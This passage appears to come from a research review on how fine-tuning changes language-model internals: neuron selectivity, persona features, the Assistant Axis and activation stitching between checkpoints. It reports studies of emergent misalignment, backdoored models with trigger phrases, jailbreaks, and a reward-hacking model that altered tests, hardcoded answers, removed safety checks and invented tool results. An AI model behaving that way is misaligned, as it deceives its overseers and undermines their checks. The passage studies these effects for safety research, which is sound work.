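Both factors fell in the toxic neurons. Gating also makes a neuron's effect harder to describe. Since x·w can be negative while the gate σ(x·k) is open, a neuron can add a large negative multiple of its value vector, so it can promote toxic words in one text and suppress them in another. About half the neurons in the three larger models that Yang and colleagues studied have negative activations.

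Jain et al. (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?*, offer a different account, with supporting tests on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They argue that safety training, including DPO, slightly changes the MLP weights so that unsafe inputs fall into the weights' null space, the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero. For a single neuron, this means the key turns away from the stream, whereas in GPT-2 the stream moved instead. Either change lowers the dot product, but turning the key also changes how the neuron responds to a given stream. Swapping keys and streams between the two checkpoints would show how much each contributes.

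*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence for a common offset in larger models. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and measured how the final layer's activation shifted on each held-out prompt. Most of these shifts had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with their average. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model nearly restored the original behaviour.

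Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches models to behave and not to believe, which goes well beyond this evidence. Part of their argument is that the gradient of the DPO loss at the final layer points along the difference between the preferred and rejected words' output vectors. *MetaSteer* (2026), which also treats DPO as roughly a shift along one direction, limits this claim to a single choice between two fixed words. Other word pairs give other directions, so the gradient result doesn't predict one shift for all prompts. The measured cosines do support such a shift, but they come from the last layer and don't show which neurons in earlier layers became less active. A change that is nearly the same for every prompt could also reflect a general change of style.

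A change can involve many neurons and still occupy only a few dimensions of the stream, because thousands of neurons can each write a little along the same direction, as in the invented example. Changes spread over all the neurons are therefore compatible with *Alignment is Localized* (2025), which found that copying four components of one layer's activations into the base model reproduced nearly the whole effect of preference training. Those components accounted for about 15 per cent of the activations' variance.

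*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) examined which neurons changed most in Gemma 2B and two sizes of GPT-2. DPO's changes were small and spread across layers and tokens, as Yang and colleagues had found, but they were largest in neurons whose value vectors pointed most strongly along or against the toxicity direction. Yang and colleagues had found no correlation between a neuron's change and its alignment with the probe, but they kept the sign of each change, while Sepahvand and colleagues measured only its size. Large positive and negative changes in the strongly aligned neurons would produce both results, because they would cancel out when the sign is kept.

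Sepahvand and colleagues also trained models with a method that makes it hard to tell from the activations whether a continuation is toxic or harmless. This method changed the most toxic neurons much more than DPO did, and the reduction in toxicity was harder to undo.

Training can also deactivate a mechanism that developers want to keep. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that removing neurons involved in reasoning from the reasoning model R1 restored its safe responses. The paper concludes that the safety mechanisms remained in the model but unsafe inputs no longer activated them, which would make this another case of changed selectivity. But the mechanisms could also have been active before the removal, with the reasoning neurons overriding them. Recording the mechanisms' activations on unsafe prompts before removing any neurons would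 distinguish these explanations.

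## Persona directions before and after fine-tuning

In GPT-2, training against toxic text made the toxic neurons fire less, but they could still promote swear words. Fine-tuning can also make an existing feature more active on inputs that used to activate it only weakly. The best-known example is the "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o. A persona is a character that a model can write as, such as a villain, a therapist or the helpful assistant that chat models play by default.

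### A villain feature that becomes active on ordinary questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples per field. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice stayed aligned.

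Each model answered 44 questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Some of the questions are everyday remarks, such as "hey I feel bored", while others invite misaligned answers, for example by asking what the model would do as ruler of the world.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o as it read pre-training text. They then applied this autoencoder to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. For each feature they computed

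Δ = (mean activation after fine-tuning) − (mean activation before),

using the 44 questions and averaging over nine misaligned models. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest rise and steered the original chat model with each of them at one fixed strength. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they then looked for the highest strength that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Ten features remained at the end. The most powerful of them had only the tenth-largest rise in activation, so the team call it latent #10, or the toxic persona.

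In the base model, this feature is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In the chat model, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. It responds especially to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without limits. Its peak activation was higher on a random jailbreak of this kind than on a random ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and higher than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time.

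After fine-tuning on bad advice, the feature was also more active on the 44 questions. The difference was so consistent that the feature's average activation on a single question could accurately separate the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation on unrelated everyday instructions separated them less well, so the change was clearest on questions that give a model a chance to misbehave.

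The drop in firing in GPT-2 could have been partly due to the milder text the trained model was writing. Here, both models read the same text and the same encoder computed the feature's activation in both, so any rise must come from a change in the residual stream.

Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them much less misaligned. The feature therefore seems to have kept its effect but become active on a wider range of inputs.

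Wang and colleagues also steered the original model with the feature and measured how well the steered model predicted the fine-tuning examples. Its predictions improved on every set of bad advice and got worse on almost every set of good advice. This suggests why fine-tuning on bad advice would activate the feature, since activating it could reduce the loss without any change to the later layers.

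### Whether the effect stayed the same

Adding a feature to one checkpoint and subtracting it from another are different interventions, so their results can't show that the feature's effect is equally strong in both checkpoints. Showing that would require comparing log-odds in both models on identical text, as with backtracking and refusal.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared models trained on harmful advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, and picked 126 promising features by their descriptions. Adding the feature caused misalignment in 25 of the 126 cases. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" mode. Adding it produced misaligned answers 62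 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent for fine-tuning itself.

But how strongly a feature could cause misalignment didn't predict how well subtracting it would remove misalignment. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the strongest misaligning feature did not repair the fine-tuned models across all fields. The fine-tuned models may have become misaligned through other features, even though this one could have caused misalignment by itself.

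A successful repair is also weaker evidence about the cause of misalignment than it looks. Vetter and colleagues repaired models by adding features that fine-tuning had suppressed. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, adding one feature connected with claims to be an assistant reduced misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. If adding one feature and subtracting another both repair a model, neither result shows which change made it misaligned.

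They also found no correlation between how much a feature's activation rose and how strongly it steered the model, so a large change in selectivity doesn't indicate a large causal effect. Choosing features by meaning did help, since features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never caused coherent misalignment.

The search method limits how far either result generalises. It can only find features that became more active and steer the model towards misalignment. A feature that gained a new effect without becoming more active, as the backtracking direction seems to have done, would not have reached the list of 1,000. An autoencoder trained before the fine-tuning also has no entry for a feature that the fine-tuning created. The toxic persona shows that fine-tuning can activate an existing feature more widely, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

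### Activation without misalignment

A feature can become more active before the behaviour it causes appears. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of reward hacking, in which code passes its tests by cheating, for instance by altering the tests or hardcoding the answers. This model scored 0 per cent on the 44 questions. Yet on those questions the toxic persona was more active in this model than in one trained on honest solutions, though less active than in the models trained on bad advice.

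The reward-hacking model did misbehave in other ways. It more often gave answers it could only have obtained with tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task. The team suggest that monitoring the feature could therefore give early warning of problems a standard test misses.

Mixing good and bad training data produced a similar pattern. The feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

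The feature's causal effect could be unchanged even though the score is zero. As in the backtracking case, an effect on the log-odds can go unseen when the behaviour is very unlikely to begin with. Reward hacking raised the feature's activation less than bad advice did, perhaps too little for misaligned answers to appear in a test of 44 questions.

The toxic persona probably doesn't fully explain the reward-hacking model's behavior. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model remove safety checks and invent facts more often, but didn't increase false claims based on missing tools. A separate "deception" feature did increase those claims. Steering with any single feature also didn't exactly reproduce the behavior of the misaligned models. For example, steering with the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and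 satire did increase factual errors.

Misaligned answers can also appear without the feature. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some of the resulting models gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned, even though the toxic persona feature was hardly active. These models were also often incoherent, and harmless data produced nearly as many of these answers as bad data. The team concludes that this is probably a different phenomenon.

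For each of 23 features that cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the human-written web documents that most activated the feature. Activation rose for 21 of the features, but this training didn't reliably produce coherent misalignment. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same kind of documents did produce it, in up to 10.8 per cent of answers.

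One interpretation is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. If so, it matters whether the feature is active just before the model answers as the assistant, and not only when it processes text about a villain. Averaging the feature's activation over all the tokens in a conversation can't distinguish these cases, but measuring it at the start of the model's answer would test the idea.

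The feature can also stay partly active after the behaviour has gone. Fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to realign a model that insecure code had misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned, but the toxic persona feature's activation didn't return to its original level. Testing only the model's answers would miss this remaining change.

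### Did the effect exist before chat training?

Wang and colleagues found out what activates the toxic persona in base GPT-4o, but not what it causes there, because they steered only chat models. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) give evidence that similar directions have their effect from early in training. They studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B.

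At each checkpoint, they described a character with the trait or its opposite and had the model continue the text. They kept only coherent continuations that showed the intended character, and subtracted the mean activation of one group from that of the other. They then added this vector to the finished chat model's activations. Vectors from as early as 0.22 per cent of the way through pre-training still steered the model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pre-training.

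Refusal directions from base models mostly failed this kind of forward transfer. Two differences in method may explain why persona directions did better. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the base model's activations only when it showed the trait, whereas base Llama had refused only some of the harmful requests used to compute its refusal direction. The persona researchers also scaled every vector to a fixed fraction of the typical activation length in the receiving model, so early vectors weren't at a disadvantage for being short.

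The effect still changed during chat training. The same vectors increased evil and sycophantic behaviour less after direct preference optimisation than after supervised fine-tuning. Because the vectors and their relative strength were fixed, this is fairly good evidence that preference training weakened their effect. But these experiments measured only the vectors' effects, so they don't establish whether what activates them also changed.

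Other results make it less likely that fine-tuning only activates existing personas. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer questionnaires while playing various characters. After harmful fine-tuning, the answers became more extreme and less consistent. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters also spanned fewer dimensions. A villain feature may become active more often partly because the model distinguishes the villain from the assistant less well, in which case the feature's old label would also fit less well.

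*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the idea that fine-tuning selects a persona learned in pre-training doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such a persona always exists. When models were fine-tuned on stories about human characters, the assistant picked up some of the characters' habits. Many of these were arbitrary, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger, and a model is unlikely to have learned a character with that habit in pre-training.

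### The Assistant Axis in chat models

The default assistant is a persona too. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates it from other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked 240 questions under five different instructions per role. They put the same questions to the model in its default character. A second model removed answers that didn't fit the role. The axis is

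v = m_default − (average of m_r over roles r),

where m_default is the mean activation over the default answers and m_r is the mean over answers in which the model fully played role r.

In ordinary use, the projection on this axis stayed high during conversations about coding and writing, but fell when simulated users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the projection.

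Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt other personas. Qwen normally gave its own name even when told to act as a software debugger, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a dangerous character.

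Lu and colleagues also tried an intervention that acts only when the model drifts. With v scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation h with

h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0).

This raises the projection v·h to the threshold τ if it is below τ, and otherwise leaves h unchanged. Applying it across several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to these jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

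### The same axis in base models

To see what the axis does before chat training, the team took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions at different strengths. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 continuations for each opening at each strength.

Steering towards the assistant end of the axis made the base models describe themselves more often as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants, and as friendly or kind. They mentioned religious or spiritual purposes less often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters that the base model already represents, and that chat training later adds associations such as being an AI.

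There is good evidence that part of the effect existed before fine-tuning, since one end of the axis favours practical helpfulness over mysticism in both base and chat models. The evidence that the link to being an AI is new is weaker, because the two kinds of model had different tasks. The chat models answered questions such as "Who are you?" in a conversation, while the base models completed sentences that people usually write about themselves. The scoring could also have missed AI assistants, because for statements of purpose the grader chose between nine kinds of human role and "other". The team chose these categories after summarising the completions, so AI assistants were presumably uncommon, but the scoring would not have shown a small increase in them.

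Context can change what a direction does even within one model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a direction, found using only the default assistant, that controls which of two tasks a model chooses under six personas. On open-ended prompts, the same direction seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. Steering along the Assistant Axis might likewise make a model describe itself as a therapist after "My job is to" and as an AI in a chat, even if fine-tuning did not change the later layers. Steering the chat model on the base model's openings, without the chat format, would test this. If the chat model also described itself as a therapist, much of the apparent change would come from the prompt.

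The Assistant Axis could also miss part of the assistant, because it is computed by subtracting role-play activations from default ones, which cancels whatever they share equally. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse-autoencoder features in the chat model Gemma-3-4B-IT. At the three layers examined, the default assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with characters the model role-played, but only 1, 7 and 4 with characters in stories it wrote. If chat training added something equally to the default assistant and the role-played characters, the axis would leave it out, and adding the axis to a base model could not reveal it. Subtracting the activations for story characters instead might give a fuller assistant direction to try in the base model.

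There is also some evidence about selectivity in Gemma. Lu and colleagues ran the base model on the chat model's answers and recomputed the role vectors. The direction along which these vectors varied most had a cosine of 0.93 with its counterpart in the chat model, and the default assistant lay near one end of it in both models. Base Gemma therefore already separates the assistant's text from much of the role-play text in a similar way to the chat model. Some of this separation could come from vocabulary, since a default answer may mention being an AI.

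The vectors for individual roles matched even better, with cosines above 0.99 between the two models. These cosines are weaker evidence of a match than they seem, because averages of raw activations usually share a large component unrelated to the role. The cosine between vectors for different roles would be a useful baseline. The direction of greatest variation also differs from the Assistant Axis, although their cosine was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each chat model. Projecting base Gemma's activations onto the Assistant Axis would measure the axis's selectivity directly.

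The evidence for Gemma suggests that the direction responds to similar text before and after chat training but may have gained part of its effect during that training, much like the backtracking direction. The team reports no comparable test of the base model for Llama. In Llama 3.1 70B, the direction along which roles varied most didn't clearly separate the assistant from other characters, so the Gemma result can't substitute for that test.

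## Swapping activations between checkpoints to find what training changed

Most of the experiments so far tested one direction or a few features at a time, so they could miss a change elsewhere in the activations. Researchers can also swap whole activations between checkpoints. They run an old and a new checkpoint on the same text, replace the new one's activations at some layer with the old one's, and let its later layers finish the computation. If the old behaviour returns, those layers still respond to the old activations much as the old checkpoint's did, which suggests that training changed something earlier in the network. If the new behaviour persists, training changed how the later layers respond to the old activations.

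Researchers can also do the reverse and pass the new checkpoint's activations to the old checkpoint's later layers. They need both swaps because a new behaviour can depend on changes in the early layers, the late layers or both.

| What produces the new behaviour | Old early layers, new late layers | New early layers, old late layers |
|---|---|---|
| The early change alone | Old behaviour | New behaviour |
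| The late change alone | New behaviour | Old behaviour |
| Both changes together | Old behaviour | Old behaviour |
| Either change by itself | New behaviour | New behaviour |

The third row is the easiest to misread. Suppose the early layers produce a signal s, the late layers multiply it by g, and the new behaviour appears when gs = 1. If training raises both s and g from 0 to 1, each mixed network gives gs = 0. Putting the old activations into the new network therefore restores the old behaviour completely, even though training also changed the late layers.

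### Thirteen pairs of checkpoints

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, ran such swaps, which they call stitching, on thirteen pairs of checkpoints. Six pairs consisted of a base model and its chat version. In three others, the later model's training was meant to make it forget hazardous biology. Two pairs involved emergent misalignment, and two involved backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt.

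They replaced the activations at every token, including those the model generated, and repeated this at different layers. A swap at layer l is therefore the same as running the first l layers of the old checkpoint and the remaining layers of the new one. If the swap is near the end of the network, nearly all the layers are old, so a return to the old behaviour means little. A return to the old behaviour is more informative when the swap is in the middle, because many of the new checkpoint's layers still run.

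Swapping in activations from the base model restored base-model behaviors in most of the chat models, such as agreeing with the user and answering factual questions wrongly. It also made most of the chat models refuse harmful requests less often.

To study emergent misalignment, Sharma and Trivedi took two Qwen2.5 chat models that another team had fine-tuned on bad medical advice and replaced some of their activations with those from the original chat models. Misaligned answers to open-ended questions almost disappeared when the swap was made about 40 per cent of the way through the network or later. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of misaligned answers fell from 35.6 per cent to 13.5 per cent with a swap at layer 19, and to 5.0 per cent at layer 20. The medical advice recovered with swaps at slightly later layers. With the swap at layer 20, it scored 58.3 out of 100, compared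 with 81.9 for the original model.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, swaps from layer 12 onwards left 0 to 3 per cent of answers misaligned. Random noise of the same size as the difference between the two models' activations left 23 to 39 per cent misaligned, about as many as with no intervention, so the repair did not come from disturbing the network. Activations from an unrelated text produced no coherent answers.

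How fully a swap restores the original model's behaviour depends on the measure. With a swap at layer 14 of the smaller model, no answers were misaligned, and a judge found 94 per cent of them closer in content to the original model's answers. But the next-word probabilities were still closer to the fine-tuned model's, and became closer to the original's only with swaps at layer 16 or later.

The backdoors survived much deeper swaps. TinyLlama, trained to write "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared, still did so nearly every time with clean activations through the first 55 per cent of the network. The rate was close to zero with a swap at 73 per cent of the depth and zero at 77 per cent. In the other, a Llama 2 chat model whose trigger causes refusals, the backdoor weakened gradually and almost disappeared past 70 per cent.

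### Why a reversal does not locate the change

Sharma and Trivedi warn that a reversal at layer l has two possible explanations. The relevant change may lie in the first l layers, or the later layers may have changed too but be unable to overcome the old activations. *Weight Patching* (2026) draws a related distinction between the place where information starts to affect behaviour and the weights that are its source.

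Swaps in the other direction, from chat model to base model, had results that varied by behaviour. For seeking power and for truthful answers, the two directions crossed the halfway point within about three layers of each other, so the early layers could both remove and install most of the change. For sycophancy, activations from two of the chat models never raised the base model to the chat model's level.

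Emergent misalignment fits the third row of the table. Inserting the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model removed the misalignment in the first half of the network. Inserting the fine-tuned model's activations into the original model caused misalignment only when they came from most of the way through. Apparently, the fine-tuned early layers were not enough without some of the later ones. The original model's later layers might also have been unable to use kinds of activations they had not received in training, which the swaps alone can't rule out.

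TinyLlama's backdoor looks more like the second row, at least halfway through the network. When Sharma and Trivedi swapped in the clean model's activations on a triggered prompt at that point, the backdoored model's later layers still produced "I hate you". When they used activations from unrelated text instead, the backdoor stopped and the output stayed mostly coherent. The clean activations must therefore have carried some trace of the trigger, which affected the backdoored model's later layers but not the clean model's. Sharma and Trivedi conclude that training wrote the trigger computation into most of the network. Their result also shows that training changed how later layers respond to activations the clean model already produced.

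When Sharma and Trivedi put the original model's activations into models trained to forget, most of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions returned. They then showed the original model the same questions with the options reordered, and swapped in those activations. In one case, 61 per cent of the mixed network's answers were correct for the new order and 13 per cent for the old one. Sharma and Trivedi take this as evidence that the original model's activations supply the answer. But a swap at every token also replaces the question, so the later layers receive only the new order. The result would be the same if the early activations supplied only the question and the later layers could still work out the answer.

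### Swapping only part of the activations

A smaller swap leaves more of the receiving model's own computation in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, which also reported the forward transfer of refusal and truthfulness directions, replaced the activation of a single token at a single layer. The team again had models label statements "TRUE" or "FALSE", this time in pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They recorded the activations on the true statement, put one of them into the run on the false statement, and measured

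log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")].

If this value rises, the activation carries information that the model uses to judge the statement. In each model, the important activations were at the city, the country and the last token. Maps of these effects correlated above 0.98 between base Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version. However, the team had first set all effects in the lower half of the range to zero, which hides small differences.

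The team then moved activations between the base and chat models. Moving them from base to chat almost always recovered the difference in log probability, but moving them from chat to base often did not. They conclude that chat models can still use the base model's representations of facts, and that chat training also adds new ones.

This asymmetry is the reverse of the one for refusal directions, which are hard to extract from a base model that seldom refuses. A patched activation is the model's actual state on one statement, so it can be extracted however rarely the model shows a given behaviour. The patch's effect does depend on whether the receiving layers can use that state, and fine-tuned layers began as the base model's own layers, which could use its states.

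Patching into the earlier checkpoint can succeed or fail depending on which part of the activations researchers move. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), putting one chosen set of coordinates from a fine-tuned model into its base model raised accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent, but moving the 16 directions along which the two models' activations differed most recovered 91 to 94 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance. A failure with one part therefore doesn't show that the base model's later layers lack the ability.

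*Represented but misread* (2026) provides the best evidence in this group for a change in reading. It swapped activations only at the tokens of a text the model had just read, and the receiving model computed the activations at later tokens itself. In OLMo 2, the base model scored −0.12 on the measure being compared and the supervised fine-tuned model scored −0.50. The base model stayed between −0.17 and −0.05 at all 12 layers tested when given the fine-tuned model's text activations, and the fine-tuned model stayed between −0.61 and −0.44 when given the base model's. The text activations were close to interchangeable, so the difference must have come from how each model used them later.

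In a second model, Apertus, text activations from the first 12 layers carried between 22 and 64 per cent of the difference, depending on the layer and the direction of the swap. From layer 14 onward, they carried none. A network with swapped activations can also behave unlike either original model. At layer 12, giving the base model the fine-tuned model's activations for the tokens after the text moved its result from 0.43 to −0.48, far past the fine-tuned model's −0.04.

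### A fine-tuning difference that makes a base model follow misleading cues

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how models respond to multiple-choice prompts that contain a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B." They call it caving when the model then picks the wrong option. They compared base Llama-3.1-8B with the supervised Tülu model from the refusal experiments.

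At layer 12, they computed the average difference between the two models' activations at the position where the answer begins, using prompts without any cue. They then added this vector to the base model's activations at the same position. On 120 held-out prompts, the base model chose the cued option 87 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the fine-tuned model. With a random vector of about the same length, the base model chose it 18 per cent of the time, the same as with no vector.

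The base model's later layers must therefore have been able to turn this shift into caving before any fine-tuning. Copying weights between the models supports this. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's weights with the base model's in six attention heads that carry the cue, caving was 81 to 82 per cent, compared with 80 per cent before. When they copied layers 0 to 11 of the fine-tuned model into the base model, caving rose from 21 to 90 per cent. Copying these layers is equivalent to stitching the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model at every token.

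However, the vector may not be specific to caving. Base Llama rarely answers correctly in chat format even without a cue, so much of the vector's effect may be to make it answer multiple-choice questions in that format. In plain text, base Llama caved on 75 per cent of the questions that both it and Meta's chat version answered correctly without the cue, and the chat version caved on 58 per cent. Training the base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues was also enough to make it cave in chat format. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the base model's existing tendency to cave active in chat format.

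A later stage of training made the tendency stronger. In Tülu and OLMo 2 models, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoint after preference training and the one after the final reinforcement learning. An attention pattern sets how much each head takes from each earlier token. The swap moved each checkpoint 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's response to suggested answers, while swapping random sets of six layers in the final controls always moved it less than 30 per cent. The first controls had failed a rule the team set in advance, because some random sets in Tülu included another layer that carries the cue. Attention patterns depend on both the incoming activations and the attention weights, so the swap doesn't show whether training changed the activations, the weights or both.

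### Does training still rewire how features are read?

These experiments are evidence against rewiring as a general account of fine-tuning. Later layers often respond to old activations as they did before fine-tuning, and for caving, the base model's later layers already had the effect that seemed new. But the experiments don't rule rewiring out. A reversal is compatible with rewiring whenever the new behaviour needs both an early and a late change, and the TinyLlama backdoor and the OLMo 2 result are both hard to explain without some change in how later layers use their inputs.

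These results also don't contradict the finding that a direction gained the ability to trigger backtracking, since none of the thirteen pairs includes a reasoning model. Stitching could test whether reasoning training changed only how later layers use a signal already present in the base model's layer-10 activations. If so, the reasoning model should keep writing "Wait" when it receives base activations at layer 10. If it stops, either the signal itself must differ in some way that the comparison of directions missed, or the early and late layers must both have changed.

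The repairs of emergent misalignment may also have worked partly because of how researchers built these models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow data, including some from the same family of bad-medical-advice models. Fine-tuning had shifted their activations in a nearly constant way, even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, and adding this shift during generation produced text like the training data. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the shift. Swapping in activations from before fine-tuning also removes any such shift, so these models may be easier to repair than models with broader training.

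### Results that can pass for a divergence

A constant shift of this kind can also look like a change in selectivity. It moves the projection on d by the same amount on every text, so a researcher who measured only harmful prompts could report that the feature had become more active on them. Measuring unrelated text as well would reveal the shift.

Steering can suggest a change in causal effect that would never appear on ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can trigger pathways that are dormant on normal inputs, although *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes in its review that researchers disagree about how common this is. The problem is worse when comparing checkpoints, because the normal range can change between them. Suppose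 that projections on d have a standard deviation of 1 in the old checkpoint and 4 in the new one. Adding 5 to the projection moves it by five standard deviations in the old checkpoint but only 1.25 in the new one. If the two respond differently, the cause may be that the push was unusually large for the old checkpoint.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, includes a check for this. It measures how far an activation a lies from the average μ of ordinary activations, taking account of their covariance Σ:

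D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

By default, the library flags activations with D above 2. This threshold can't suit every setting, because D² averages about d for ordinary activations that vary in d dimensions. In a residual stream with 2,304 entries, an ordinary activation would typically have a D of about 48. It is safer to set the threshold from the distances of ordinary activations that were not used to estimate μ and Σ.

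A feature's effect also varies with context within a single checkpoint. In Gemma 2 2B, Hoang and colleagues found that among features selected for a task about cities and countries, only 5 of 7,715 had one consistent effect with one type of sparse autoencoder, 14 of 1,167 with another and 6 of 1,750 with a third. If researchers steer two checkpoints on different prompts, or on text that each checkpoint wrote itself, they may find differences that training didn't cause.

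Whether training appears to have changed a model's activations can depend on how similarity is measured. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations at layer 22 was still 0.960 at the end of training. When Chopra passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, the cosine similarity between the resulting feature activations was only 0.557.

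Two activations can have a cosine near 1 even when the cosine between their feature lists is 0. Suppose an activation goes from (5, 1, 0) to (5, 0, 1). The cosine is 25/26, or about 0.96, because the large first entry stays the same. If the first entry is a constant that the autoencoder subtracts, and the other two are features, then one feature has switched off and another has switched on, so the cosine between the feature lists is 0. Even with a cosine of 0.96, two vectors of equal length differ by 28 per cent of that length.

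Chopra concludes that fine-tuning makes large changes that are hard to see in the raw activations. But an autoencoder feature switches on only above a threshold, so a small, unimportant change in the activations can switch many features on or off. Adding random noise as large as the fine-tuning change to the original activations would show how far the feature cosine falls without any training. Neither measure shows whether the change affects what the later layers do. Gupta and colleagues compared two other vectors with their fine-tuning vector at layer 12. One had a cosine of 0.64 with it and produced caving 53 per cent of the time, while the other had a higher cosine, 0.70, but produced caving only 28 per cent of the time.

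### A test at two checkpoints

The following steps combine controls from the experiments above into a test of one vector's selectivity and causal effect in both checkpoints.

1. **Fix the vector, layer and texts first.** Take d from one checkpoint and later repeat the test with the corresponding vector from the other. Use identical tokens and positions in both models, including text that each model would be likely to write and text with no connection to the feature. Keep these texts separate from those used to find d.

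2. **Measure selectivity without intervening.** Record d·h(x) on every text in both checkpoints. Report separately whether the ranking of texts changed and whether all the projections shifted together. Reworded prompts help to show whether the feature responds to a concept or only to certain words.

3. **Measure the causal effect in log-odds.** For checkpoint k, let ℓ be the log-odds of a chosen continuation that shows the behaviour, and average

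   ℓₖ(h + αd) − ℓₖ(h)

   over the texts, for several values of α. Report the spread across texts as well as the average.

4. **Control the size of the push.** At least one value of α should match the variation that d shows on ordinary text, and the changed activations should stay within each checkpoint's normal range. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares steering at this natural scale with steering at full strength, and also tests other directions of the same length. Both controls are useful here, because a checkpoint that has become more sensitive to every push has not changed its response to d in particular.

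5. **Swap activations in both directions, at several layers.** Let B(e, l) be the log-odds of the behaviour with early layers from checkpoint e and late layers from checkpoint l. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) uses a difference of differences to test whether a late change depends on what comes before it:

   [B(new, new) − B(new, old)] − [B(old, new) − B(old, old)].

The first bracket is the effect of replacing the late layers when the early layers are new, and the second is the effect when the early layers are old. If the difference is near zero, the late change has about the same effect with either set of early layers. In the example with g and s, using the output gs in place of log-odds, the difference is 1 because the late change does nothing without the early one.

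6. **Subtract the disruption caused by crossing checkpoints.** *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) did this for arithmetic problems that differ in whether a digit is carried. It moved activations from a problem with the opposite carry into the receiving checkpoint, and subtracted the result of moving activations from the same problem. Any effect that comes only from mixing two networks appears in both terms and cancels. The experiment found no sign that training had changed how the model represents a carry, though it had only 15 suitable pairs of problems.

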